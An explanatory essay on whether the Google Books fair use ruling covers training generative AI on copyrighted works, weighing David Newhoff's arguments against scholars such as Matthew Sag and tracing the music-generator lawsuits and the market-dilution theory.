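# David Newhoff on whether the Google Books ruling makes AI training fair use

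## What the Google Books court decided, and on what conditions

David Newhoff argues that a company that trains generative AI on copyrighted works without permission cannot rely on *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit ruling that let Google scan millions of library books for a search engine. In *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, he writes that Google's tool helped people find out about books, whereas a generative model (an AI system that produces new text, images or sound) gives its users no such information and may replace authors. Newhoff writes the copyright blog The Illusion of More, where the piece appeared, and says he joined the fight over copyright in 2011.

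A developer trains a model by running it on a large number of copied works and adjusting its numerical parameters. If the copies are unlicensed, the developer needs a legal defence, which in the United States is usually fair use.

### Fair use and its four factors

US copyright gives authors control over the copying of their works and over derivative works such as translations and film versions. Fair use permits some copying without a licence. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, starting in England soon after the first copyright statute of 1710. Congress wrote it into US statute only in 1976, and meant to restate what judges were already doing, not to change it. The House committee behind the 1976 Act thought a general definition impossible and left each case to be decided on its own facts, in a passage that Open Casebook's *Week 8* reprints. The party that did the copying must prove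 that it was fair use.

Under section 107 of the Act, a judge must consider at least these factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Newhoff gives much the same list in The Illusion of More's *Reversal in Thomson Reuters Case May Bode Well For Copyright Owners*. He describes the fourth factor as mainly about whether the use replaces one that the copyright owner has the exclusive right to exploit. Judges weigh the four factors together, but not equally. The Supreme Court called the fourth the most important in 1985, while the second rarely decides a case.

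Much of the argument about AI concerns the word "transformative", which is not on the list. The Supreme Court made it central to the first factor in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a dispute over a rap group's parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". A lower court had ruled against the group because it sold the parody for profit. The justices disagreed. They asked whether the new work merely replaced the old one or added something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and they held that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

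Whether a use is "transformative" in the legal sense depends on the reason for borrowing. A film made from a novel transforms it in the everyday sense, but the film-maker still needs a licence because the film is a derivative work. A parodist has to imitate the original to make fun of it. A satirist with some other target could write something new, so the Court wanted a justification from anyone who borrowed merely "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh".

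In May 2023, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court insisted more strongly that copying be justified. Warhol had based *Orange Prince*, a portrait of the musician Prince, on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and a magazine later ran the portrait on the cover of a tribute to him. The justices held 7–2 that this was not a fair use of the photograph, as Ochoa (2023) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*. Warhol's picture looked different and arguably carried a different message, but on a magazine cover it served a purpose that Goldsmith's photograph could have served, and the use was commercial. Copying in those circumstances needs some further justification, and the majority found none.

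Newhoff takes *Warhol* to mean that new expression must comment in some way on the work it borrows from. That slightly overstates the doctrine. In the Google case, the Second Circuit had already read *Campbell* as requiring a justification for the taking. It named comment and criticism among the best recognised justifications, but accepted that a taking with no bearing on the original "may well be fair use" if the copier can justify it. Newhoff also separates disputes over new expression, such as *Warhol*, from disputes over a new tool with a purpose of its own. Google Books was a dispute over a tool. And because the court in that case required a justification eight years before *Warhol*, the later decision does not by itself undermine its ruling.

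### What Google copied and what it showed

In 2004 Google began making agreements with major research libraries, including those of Harvard, Oxford and Michigan. The libraries chose the books, and Google scanned each one in full, extracted machine-readable text, and built an index. By the time of the appeal it had processed more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and most out of print. Some were old enough to be out of copyright. The Authors Guild, the writers' organisation that brought the case together with individual authors, put the number of copyrighted books at about 4 million in its statement *Supreme Court Declines to Review Fair Use Finding* (2016).

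The authors sued Google in September 2005. The parties proposed a settlement that would have paid rights holders and let Google do much more with the scans, but the trial court rejected it in 2011 as unfair to authors outside the negotiations. In 2013 the same court gave Google summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial that a judge may give when the important facts are not genuinely disputed. The authors appealed.

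A visitor to Google Books could search for a word and get a list of every book that contained it, with the number of times it appeared in each. A companion tool charted how often words had appeared in print over the centuries, so a historian could see, for instance, when writers stopped treating "the United States" as a plural. Google showed no advertising to people using the book search and took no payment when they followed its links to buy a book.

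Google also displayed snippets, the short fragments of page around a search term. It divided an ordinary page into eight horizontal snippets, so a snippet from a 24-line page was three lines long. For any one search term, a visitor saw at most three snippets from a book and never more than one from a page. Repeating the search or using another computer brought up the same three. Different search terms could bring up others, so Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, about 22% of the text. It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where three lines might be all the reader wanted. From 2005 it also excluded any book from snippet view if the rights holder asked.

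The plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around these limits. Their researchers spent weeks running searches on their clients' books but never recovered as much as 16% of a book's text, and most of what they recovered was in scattered strips. The judges thought even this figure overstated the danger, since a reader could do little with every word of a book if the words were in alphabetical order. They added that a coherent block of 16% would have raised "a very different question".

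### The two conditions

Judge Pierre Leval wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel of three. The panel found that Google's copying gave the public information about the books and did not give the public a substantial substitute for their protected expression. Google needed both findings to win. Leval wrote that even a valuable, transformative purpose would not excuse copying that revealed so much of a work that people could use the copy in place of the original.

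On the first point, the panel had "no difficulty" with the search function. It drew on earlier cases that had excused complete copies because they served a different purpose from the originals: small images that led searchers to full-size pictures, a database for detecting plagiarism, and the search tool of HathiTrust, a library consortium that used Google's scans. Snippets raised a harder problem, because HathiTrust had shown no text. The panel answered that the number of hits alone is often useless. For example, a snippet can show a reader looking for books on Einstein's theories that a book with 39 mentions of "Einstein" is referring to the author's cat.

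That purpose also justified copying entire books, which would ordinarily weigh against Google under the third factor. A search engine that had scanned only half of a book could not reliably report whether a word appeared in it. The panel gave less weight to how much Google copied than to how much text the public could see. Google's hope of profit did not change the result, because its purpose was so different and it competed so little with the books, and because publishers of news, reviews and parodies also seek profit. The second factor made no difference, and the judges said they would have decided the same way if the books had been fiction.

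The finding on substitution needed more explanation because the panel accepted that authors would lose some sales to snippets. It gave the example of a student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The student searches for "Roosevelt polio", finds a snippet from a 1981 biography that gives the year as 1921, and no longer has any reason to buy or borrow the book. But the student needed only a fact, and copyright protects an author's way of expressing facts rather than the facts themselves. Google could have taken the date from the biography and told the student without infringing copyright, and including three lines of the biographer's prose did not change that.

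A lost sale could count against Google if the snippet satisfied someone's wish to read the author's own prose, but the judges thought this would be rare because the snippets were so short and disjointed. Even if some lost sales were certain, they would not tip the fourth factor against Google unless the effect on the market was meaningful or significant.

The panel treated the claim for lost licensing income in much the same way. The plaintiffs pointed to actual and proposed schemes for licensing digitised books to companies. The panel replied that those schemes let people read substantial portions of the books, and that an author has no exclusive right to supply information about her own book. It also contrasted snippets with the ringtones in an earlier case. Ringtone sellers choose a song's best-loved passage because customers want to hear it, whereas a snippet appears wherever the search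 term falls.

The panel limited its approval of snippets to the product it was reviewing, "at least as presently structured". If Google gave readers access to the scans, the authors' claim "would be strong". The judges also took seriously the argument that hackers might steal the scans and destroy the market for the books, but rejected it because Google had shown that its security was good and the authors had found no thefts.

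Leval began his analysis by remarking that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". Newhoff writes in The Illusion of More's *Why Machine Training AI with Protected Works is Not Fair Use* that the court acknowledged it was pushing those boundaries. Leval's remark is milder, since it describes the dispute and not the ruling, and a few pages later the same judges found the central question easy. Still, their repeated qualifications about snippet view suggest that they thought Google's use was close to the limit.

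### Who must follow the ruling, and why AI developers cite it

A federal appeals court's decision binds the trial courts beneath it and, generally, its own later panels. The Second Circuit covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, as MediaPost noted in *Supreme Court Won't Hear Authors' Challenge To Google Books* (2016). A judge in California or Delaware may find Leval's reasoning persuasive but is free to reject it.

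The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the Second Circuit's "singular focus" on transformative use had overridden the factors Congress wrote into the statute. The Court declined to hear the case on 18 April 2016, as Fortune reported in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Google Book-Scanning Case* (2016). The justices gave no reasons, and Justice Kagan took no part, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Rejects Google Books Appeal*. Such a refusal leaves the lower ruling in force without endorsing it, as Nova Southeastern University's *Is a "Mirror Copy" a Transformative Fair Use?* points out in response to headlines saying the Court had rejected the appeal.

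The case appeals to AI developers because Google copied millions of whole books without permission and with a profit motive, and the court held the copying fair. Rachel Brooke, a lawyer at Authors Alliance, a group whose founders included authors who had sided with Google, drew the parallel in 2023. In her view, the ruling establishes that using copyrighted works as input does not make the output infringing, and that a socially beneficial purpose can outweigh a commercial motive. She also maintains that a model's output cannot substitute for the works used to train it. That last claim needs separate evidence. The Second Circuit had the results of weeks of effort to extract a substitute from Google Books, but those results don't show what a user can extract from a generative model.

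Newhoff has never been enthusiastic about the ruling. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, he observed on The Illusion of More that various pundits and advocates were hailing a victory for fair use. Years later he wrote that the decision "arguably exceeds" the purpose of fair use, which he takes to be promoting new authorship. The Authors Guild had criticized the ruling more strongly in 2016, describing an "unprecedented expansion" of the doctrine. In the same passage, Newhoff accepts that people of good intent can disagree about the case and that Google Books, which he has used many times, is a useful research tool for authors. He argues that AI developers' fair use defence should fail even if the Second Circuit was right about Google Books.

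## Whether training serves the same purpose as a book search tool

Newhoff has made this argument twice. In early 2023, soon after artists sued the companies behind several image generators, he argued that training in general was not fair use. His post on the Google Books defence followed in late 2023. Both posts rely mainly on the first fair use factor.

In the later post, Newhoff starts from Leval's remark that Google copied books "to provide otherwise unavailable information about the originals". People received that information, and some of them could use it to write. Newhoff argues that the information extracted in AI training informs only the machine, though a developer might call training informational too. In his example, an image generator acquires the ability to make pictures that look like those of Renaissance painters, but it does not teach its user about the painters or point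 to their work. He admits in a footnote that this oversimplifies what the systems can do.

His other main argument, made in early 2023, is based on the premise that copyright and fair use both exist to promote new authorship. US law recognises only human authors. The developer does not choose the words or shapes in any particular output, and a user who types a prompt generally has too little control over them to count as the author. Newhoff concluded that the system produces works without authors, so copying books to build it does not serve the purpose that justifies fair use. If the system also replaces working authors, he argued, it defeats that purpose. In late 2023 he cited Anna Indiana, an AI "singer/songwriter", as a primitive example of what developers were aiming for.

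Newhoff also thinks a judge considering a model that makes pictures or songs should ignore what AI might do for medicine or security, and should give no credit for advances in computer science. A footnote in the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, quoted by the copyright blog Copyhype, gives him some support. In it, the majority denied that its decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a software case Google won, had made every innovative use transformative.

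### One novel in both systems

Suppose a library gives Google a recent novel about a lighthouse keeper. Google scans every page, extracts the text and adds it to the index. It also keeps the page images, partly so it can extract the text again when the software improves, and the library may download its own copy. A reader who searches for "foghorn" might learn that the word appears 41 times in the novel. The reader also sees up to three snippets, a list of the words the author used most, and sometimes links to shops and libraries that have the book. These results are all either information about the novel or short excerpts from it.

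An AI developer also begins with a complete copy. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, explains in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024) that developers typically store the works they train on because they need to remove duplicates, filter out toxic material and perhaps train the model again later. Software then splits the novel into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a number.

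During training, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. Suppose the novelist wrote "the keeper climbed the stairs", and after "the keeper climbed the" the model gives "stairs" a probability of 5%. The training software changes the model's parameters slightly to raise that probability. It does the same for the rest of the novel and a vast number of other texts. The finished model consists of the resulting parameters. Readers can't look up the novel in them as they can in Google's index, although models do sometimes reproduce passages from works used in training.

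The output depends on the user's request. It may be a letter to a landlord, with no traceable contribution from the novel, or a new story about a lighthouse. But people also ask chatbots about books and get answers, such as a summary of the novel or a list of similar books, so Newhoff's argument is too broad. His description fits an image generator much better. Part of his distinction still holds, because Google copied each book to answer questions about that book, while a developer copies the novel to improve a system that writes and would have the same reason to copy it even if no user ever asked about it.

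### Sag's theory of non-expressive use

Newhoff objects that only the machine takes in the novel, so no person learns from it. Sag starts from almost the same fact but argues that the developer's defence is strong because no person reads the novel.

He argues that copyright protects an author's interest in controlling how original expression reaches the public, and he finds this interest throughout the law. Judges decide whether one work is too similar to another by asking how an ordinary observer would see them. They generally refuse to find infringement in unpublished drafts. The performance and display rights cover only public performances and displays. Copying that serves as an intermediate step and passes on little or none of the author's expression does not threaten that interest. Sag calls such copying non-expressive use and says that courts have consistently found it fair.

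His earliest example is *Sega v. Accolade*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 1992. Accolade had copied the code of Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. His later examples include the plagiarism and search cases that Leval's panel had cited.

The theory also accounts for some cases that fair use defendants lost. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let customers search them, then watch and share clips up to ten minutes long. The trial court held that copying for search was fair use, and Fox News did not challenge that part on appeal. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes over the clips, which could give customers all of the Fox programming they wanted.

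"Non-expressive use" is Sag's name for what the courts were doing, though he acknowledges that they did not use the label. Leval explained Google's victory in terms of transformative purpose. But the Authors Guild used a similar phrase when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, describing the ruling as allowing verbatim copying for a "non-expressive purpose". Sag applies the theory only to Google's scanning and indexing. He thinks the snippets, which show the author's words, needed a conventional transformative-use analysis.

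Sag (2023), in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, argued that the theory generally covers generative models, with no exception for machine learning. He treated memorisation, in which a model reproduces works used in training, as the risky edge case.

In October 2026, Sag put the argument to a judge bound by the Google Books ruling, the New York trial judge handling the authors' and news publishers' suits against OpenAI. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) formally supports neither side, but its first part strongly favours OpenAI on the first factor. Sag contends that the evidence shows training is "profoundly transformative", and that a court should measure this by what a model produces under realistic conditions. He calls the commercial motive "essentially irrelevant" for a use so transformative. If OpenAI got books from unsavoury sources, he would consider that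 under the fourth factor and not as a separate use. OpenAI (2026) uses similar language in its own motion, but under the second factor, where it argues that it used "non-expressive aspects" of published works.

Sag thinks that outputs are relevant to judging training. In September 2026 the US Justice Department told the same court that the purpose of training, to build an interactive model, differs in kind from the purpose of a text written to entertain or educate readers. Sag broadly agreed, but thought the department had separated training from output too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably generates stories that closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, plots and prose. He writes that it would be artificial to say these stories reveal nothing about the copying that made them possible. His defence of training therefore depends on what the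 model does, much as Google's depended on how snippet view worked.

Neither of Newhoff's two posts discusses this theory by name. The early 2023 post comes closest, when he allows that a developer might break works down into data so quickly that a court would find no reproduction, and the developer would then need no fair use defence. Sag, by contrast, thinks the stored copies clearly fall within the author's exclusive right of reproduction, so the developer does need a defence.

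### What the theory's critics dispute

Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, objects that the word "expression" is used in several senses, and he separates three of them in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024). One is, roughly, the author's choice and arrangement of words. Training plainly uses expression in this sense, since the software in the lighthouse example moves the model towards the very word the novelist chose.

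In one sense of the term, a use is expressive only if it leads to something similar enough to the original to infringe. Most training is therefore non-expressive, but so is most human learning. A student could photocopy a shelf of novels to learn how to write, produce a different book and claim the same defence. Copyright law gives students no such blanket exemption, and Brauneis points out that authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from.

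The remaining meaning concerns feeling. A person who reads a novel enjoys it or is bored by it, but a computer has no such reaction. Brauneis accepts that this distinguishes machines from students but denies that the difference should matter legally. Copyright protects a book's value for education as well as for entertainment, so he does not think training has a wholly different purpose.

Sag answers the student example with *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles to keep for later reading. Sag says this was not a non-expressive use. His distinction depends on whether the copy puts the author's expression in front of a new human audience, which is a better test than whether anyone enjoyed it. But it also depends on the assumption that copyright owners have no claim to the instructional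 value of their books when the books are used to train a machine. Brauneis disputes that assumption, and the Google Books panel did not need to consider it.

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, disputes the theory's factual basis in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025). She argues that works remain in the model after training because developers encode them "token by token," and that the model depends on them whenever it generates anything. She also argues that the copying in the earlier cases served a functional purpose, such as search or software compatibility, whereas AI developers exploit the expression for its own sake.

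The encoding claim is too broad if it means that the model stores every book in recoverable form. Each token affects parameters that all the other texts also affect. Brauneis, who is critical of the developers' defence, thinks verbatim reproduction is already relatively rare. He cites an experiment in which researchers made 175 million targeted attempts on image generators and obtained 94 near-copies. Charlesworth doubts that close copies are so unusual.

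Her point about expression does not depend on that dispute. She quotes the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who noted in 2017 that machine learning can draw value from how authors express ideas as well as from the facts they report. Sag's brief dismisses the claim that models "absorb" expressive value as "vague", but good prose is surely part of what makes novels useful for training, since a model trained only on factual listings such as telephone directories would write poor dialogue. Sag replies more persuasively that copyright does not stop a reader from taking an author's techniques. The developer has used protected expression to get something that may itself be unprotected, as Accolade did when it copied Sega's code. But Accolade wanted a console's technical requirements, while the developer wants to know how people write.

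Copyhype makes the argument closest to Newhoff's. It proposes that a transformative use must "relate back" to the original by giving the public some new insight into it, as a parody, a review or a search result does. Training takes part of the author's expression and yields no information about the book. The output does not even show which works influenced it most.

Copyhype adds that the developer does not need any particular book. Google had to copy a novel to make it searchable, but a developer who could not get the lighthouse story could use another. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning in 2016 in a case about a play in which a boy passes off a famous comedy routine as his own. It rejected the argument that this use was transformative, because the plot needed the boy to lie but did not need that particular lie.

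Taken as a general rule, this goes further than the Google Books opinion. Leval expressly left room for copying that is justified even though it has no bearing on the original. The panel also approved Google's word-frequency charts, which would look the same if any one novel were left out. The Second Circuit mentioned that such collections allow research into "word frequencies, syntactic patterns, and thematic markers", which sounds rather like what a language model picks up. The comedy routine also reached a paying audience, which a novel used in training normally does not.

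Even so, the researcher with the chart learns something about the books, whereas the patterns in a language model are mostly used to write something else. Sag's theory mainly addresses substitution, one of the two findings that Google needed. It gives a good reason to think that training, considered apart from its outputs, does authors little harm of the kind copyright prevents, but it does not supply the justification Google relied on. Developers need a different justification, and the most plausible is that they have built a useful new tool for writing. Leval's opinion neither endorses nor rules out that justification.

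### Whether fair use must promote authorship

Newhoff would reject that justification unless the tool promotes authorship. The Google Books opinion only partly supports his premise. Leval described copyright's ultimate goal as expanding "public knowledge and understanding". He called authors important beneficiaries but said the primary beneficiary is the public, and he treated authors' exclusive rights as a means of serving the public.

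Section 107 lists teaching, "including multiple copies for classroom use", among the purposes that can make copying fair, even though a teacher who hands out 30 photocopies of a poem creates no new work. Google doesn't create a new work either when it reports that a word appears 41 times in a book. Newhoff answers that Google's search tool helps authors do research. If such indirect help is enough, a chatbot that helps a novelist find a hole in a plot also provides it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), arguing that both the training and the use of generative AI serve copyright's purposes.

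Sag describes the aim of fair use in terms closer to Newhoff's, as promoting the creation and spread of new works of authorship. That is a reason for having the doctrine, but it does not follow that each use must pass an authorship test. Newhoff's related complaint, that the defence would "vest rights in non-humans", is weaker still, because the party claiming fair use is the company that made the copies, not the model. Whether anyone owns the copyright in the model's output is a separate matter.

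Newhoff accepts that some AI tools might have a fair use defence. In early 2023 he contrasted "AI Alpha", which creates mostly without human direction, with "AI Beta", which helps a human author without replacing one. He thought only Beta might have the defence. By the end of the year he was more specific, writing that someone who makes enough creative choices through prompts, or uses AI to modify their own work, might reasonably claim authorship. He wrote that this purpose could favour a finding of transformative use on principles like those in Google Books.

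But Alpha and Beta can be the same product. One customer might ask a chatbot for a complete novel and sell it, while another uses the same chatbot to criticise her own drafts. The developer copied the training books once, before either customer used the chatbot, so a court cannot easily hold that the copying was fair for one customer and unfair for the other.

Newhoff saw part of this problem. In late 2023, he wrote that Google Books was a finished product with a clear purpose when the Second Circuit ruled on it, while nobody yet knew whether a given generative model would promote authorship or replace it. He expected courts to decide the pending cases before they had enough facts. That point is much weaker now that these products are widely used and litigants can gather evidence about what people do with them. The Justice Department's filing mentions their use for editing emails, translating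 and writing skits.

The products keep changing, and Lee (2025), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited the Supreme Court's advice in *Google v. Oracle* to decide no more than necessary when technology is moving fast. That advice supports narrow rulings about particular products, which Newhoff also favours. But the purpose of a general chatbot is now better described as mixed than as unknown. Newhoff anticipated the argument that a mixture of authored and unauthored output would be enough for fair use, but did not say why it would be wrong.

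Newhoff and Sag largely agree on medicine and security. Sag imagines a judge trying to weigh misinformation, unemployment and even human extinction against higher productivity and faster science, and concludes that fair use should rest on principles internal to copyright. The Supreme Court did consider public benefits in *Google v. Oracle*, but Newhoff later wrote on The Illusion of More that he regards the case as an outlier.

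But a rule that excludes general benefits, such as a possible cure for a disease, should also exclude general harms, such as an illustrator's lost job. Under this approach, Newhoff's fear of replacement matters only if he connects it to the fourth factor by showing harm to the market for the works that developers copied.

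## Whether competing outputs change the result

Google Books could lead a reader to a book, but the reader still had to buy or borrow it. Newhoff contrasts this with a generative model that makes works of the same kind as those its developer copied. Someone who gets a song from a music generator may never look for any of the recordings used to train it. Newhoff draws this contrast in *Music Making Gen AI*, which he wrote for The Illusion of More after the major record labels sued the music generator companies Udio and Suno in June 2024.

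### The record labels' suit against Udio

Udio and Suno turn a short written prompt into a finished song. The labels allege that both companies copied their recordings to train the models. Newhoff focuses on Udio because the labels sued it in New York, where the Google Books ruling binds the trial judge. They sued Suno in Massachusetts, and he expected the court there to follow the Second Circuit's lead.

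Newhoff thinks the second and third fair use factors clearly favour the labels, because sound recordings are highly expressive and Udio appears to have copied them whole. He allows that copying whole works might not count against Udio if a judge found its purpose transformative, as the Second Circuit did with Google.

Newhoff thinks Udio would have to rely on Google Books under the first factor, but he finds the facts too different. Google copied books to build a research tool, while Udio copied recordings to make more recordings, and people listen to both the originals and the new ones for pleasure. The labels allege in their complaint that the model's only function is "to spit out new, competing music files". Newhoff adds that Udio's purpose is commercial, so the first factor would be divided even if a court found the use transformative.

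Newhoff sees the fourth factor as closely tied to the first, because if Udio's purpose is to replace the recordings, harm to their market follows. He also thinks Udio's failure to buy licences may itself be a market harm.

Newhoff concedes that Udio can argue that its songs are new, and that a new song is no more a substitute for the recordings used in training than a Beyoncé song is for a Taylor Swift song. He calls this "a tricky moment for copyright". The labels offered examples of Udio songs that they said closely resembled famous recordings, but Newhoff writes in another post that most of what generative models produce is probably non-infringing, so the defence could cover most of Udio's output. He also accepts that Udio would have a stronger case if it were mainly a tool for people who create music, but he doubts that this describes a mass-market product that needs only a few basic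 prompts.

Newhoff answers that Udio's purpose is "holistically substitutional", meaning that it replaces human musicians as a group even if no single song replaces another. This argument is more convincing for some customers than for others. A fan waiting for the next Taylor Swift album won't accept a Udio track instead, but a café owner who wants three hours of quiet piano might, and then a pianist loses a sale. That loss differs from the one in *Warhol*, which Newhoff cites. The magazine cover in that case used Goldsmith's photograph in altered form, whereas the café's piano track may contain nothing that belonged to the pianist.

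Neither suit has yet produced a ruling on fair use. Universal agreed to drop its case against Udio in a deal announced on 29 October 2025 (Creativity Squared, *A.I. Music Copyright Win*). By July 2026 Sony was the only major label without a Udio deal, according to Moon's *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (2026). Sony's new suit covers 30,000 tracks (Mixmag, *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*). Sony filed it after the court refused to let it expand its first suit (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

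Universal and Sony also filed a second suit against Suno in September 2026, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The first suit covers 560. Suno has asked the judge to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide the first suit. Suno argues that the fair use ruling may also settle whether the labels' theory of market dilution holds, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

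### From lost sales to harm to authorship

Market dilution is the theory that a flood of AI works can harm the market for the works used in training, even if none of the new works infringes. The US Copyright Office endorsed it in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. Its reasoning was based on the speed and scale of AI output. If thousands of AI romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances that the model was trained on, and will have more trouble finding them. The Office added that a model can do harm by producing material similar in style to its training works. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but thought the wording of the fourth factor and the concerns behind the Copyright Act justified the inquiry.

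The Office's section on dilution quotes a comment from Newhoff, which he reproduces in The Illusion of More's *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*. He told the Office that generative AI, "if it does not produce market substitutes", mainly threatens "authors and future authorship", and that something that threatens authorship cannot promote it. His claim is broader than the Office's, which was still about lost sales of existing works. Newhoff is worried about harm that might remain even if no particular work lost a sale.

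He admits that the fourth factor may not reach that far. He writes that the AI industry's objection to counting generalised harm "has some merit under traditional fair use analysis", and that a court may read the factor narrowly and refuse to count such harm. He wants judges to go beyond the traditional analysis. The statute makes this difficult because it refers to the market for, or value of, "the copyrighted work", and a novelist who gives up before writing anything has no copyrighted work.

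Newhoff argues that AI "slop" on Amazon and Spotify does nothing for copyright's purpose, even if it takes no sales from anyone. He makes a similar argument about online videos that combine a human script with AI footage. He says these videos cannot further copyright's aims because they are mostly unprotectable and many of their makers want advertising revenue rather than the rewards of copyright. But the script is still a work of human authorship, even if its writer wants a share of that revenue.

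Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the dilution theory in a 2025 case against Meta, but he also found that training served a different purpose from the books. Newhoff makes a better point in asking how AI works can compete with books if their purposes differ. One possible answer is that training and output are separate uses. The developer copies a novel to build a model, and a customer later uses the model to write a rival novel. But a judge who accepts that separation under the first factor needs to explain why the rival novel should count against the developer under the fourth.

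### Whether lawful competition counts as harm

Sag and two other copyright scholars, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, think competition from a model's outputs should not count. On The Illusion of More, Newhoff quotes their response to the Federal Trade Commission, which had suggested that training on creators' work without consent might be an unfair method of competition. They wrote that competition always reduces what producers earn, whether they sell novels and paintings or cars and groceries. They consider a model's outputs "lawful competition" if they are not substantially similar to any work it was trained on.

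Newhoff replies that authors do not compete as firms do. Publishers compete to an extent, but no novelist wants every reader's undivided attention the way Meta does. Artists need other artists, and audiences benefit from the variety.

This is partly right, since a reader who enjoys one thriller often buys another. But it does not answer the legal point, and it complicates his own case. If novels don't take sales from one another, it is unclear why AI novels would. If they do, human newcomers have always taken sales from established authors, and copyright has never compensated anyone for that. Newhoff needs a relevant difference between the model and the newcomer. Scale is one, and the developer's copying is another. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) rely on the copying. They write that a thousand people who read Barbara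 Cartland and then write romances compete with her without infringing, whereas an AI system cannot generate anything without prior copying.

The wording of the fourth fair use factor gives some support to the argument that competing outputs weigh against fair use. The factor concerns the effect of "the use", which in these cases is the developer's copying, and that copying made the competing works possible.

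The Google Books opinion helps developers more on competing outputs than Newhoff allows. The panel disregarded sales lost to snippets that gave readers only a fact. A sale lost to an AI romance that takes nothing protected from a novelist seems similar, because she never owned the plot conventions and techniques it uses. The comparison still helps developers, though it isn't perfect. Google could have reported a fact without copying any prose, while a developer cannot build a model that writes romances without copying a great deal of it.

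Edward Lee, whose Senate testimony urged courts to rule narrowly on new technology, calls the dilution theory unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in "their respective Writings", and Lee argues that this cannot include protection from works that copy none of those writings. He also sees fair use as a safeguard for free speech, and argues that a court penalises one disfavoured class of creators if it denies fair use because a developer's tool produces too much lawful expression. The usual answer is that the court would be penalising the copying, which the author's exclusive right already covered. This answers Lee's first objection better than his free speech objection, because under the dilution theory the legality of the copying can still depend on how much lawful speech the tool produces.

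Sag returned to the issue in Part II of his brief in the OpenAI case, where he wrote in a heading that individual rights are "a poor fit" for "speculative collective harms". An author sues over her own book, but any one book typically has a tiny influence on a model. If the developer had left hers out, the flood of AI novels would have come anyway. Sag adds, in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, that plaintiffs will find dilution impossible to prove.

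This is a serious problem of causation, but taken strictly it would mean that a developer who copied a million books had harmed none of their authors. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so a court cannot consider only the effect of leaving out one book. Sag makes one exception. He thinks a court could count the harm if a developer uses information from a particular source to create a direct substitute for it, and so weakens the incentive to produce that source. A chatbot that reports a newspaper's investigation so fully that readers stop visiting the paper might qualify, but the exception would seldom help a novelist.

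At least 44 of the 56 friend-of-the-court briefs in the OpenAI case address dilution, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Authors Alliance calls it "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that *Bridgerton* novelist Julia Quinn has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market. On the other side, a group of entertainment unions quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the company's models improved, genre novelists would worry more about the models "substituting for them on Amazon".

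### What researchers have measured

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether readers would accept AI prose in place of a skilled writer's. In a preregistered experiment, 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, and three AI models did the same from identical instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by further training a separate copy on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were AI-written, and the writers never judged their own work.

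Before fine-tuning, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality. The general readers had no clear preference on style but already preferred the AI passages for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The researchers' statistical model puts the chance of preferring the AI passage for quality at 58% for an expert and 70% for a general reader. For fidelity to the author's style, the chances are 74% and 80%. The median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI text would still need editing to become a publishable book.

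These results make substitution plausible, but the experiment did not measure sales, the passages were short, and readers did not know which ones were AI-written. The human writers were also imitators, so the results don't show that readers prefer AI to Margaret Atwood's own prose. The experiment still comes closer than sales figures can to isolating the effect of copying an author's books, because the fine-tuned model did so much better than the prompted ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on one author's books to imitate that author should not be fair use, and that general-purpose models have a stronger claim to it. This distinction is narrower than Newhoff's and easier to defend.

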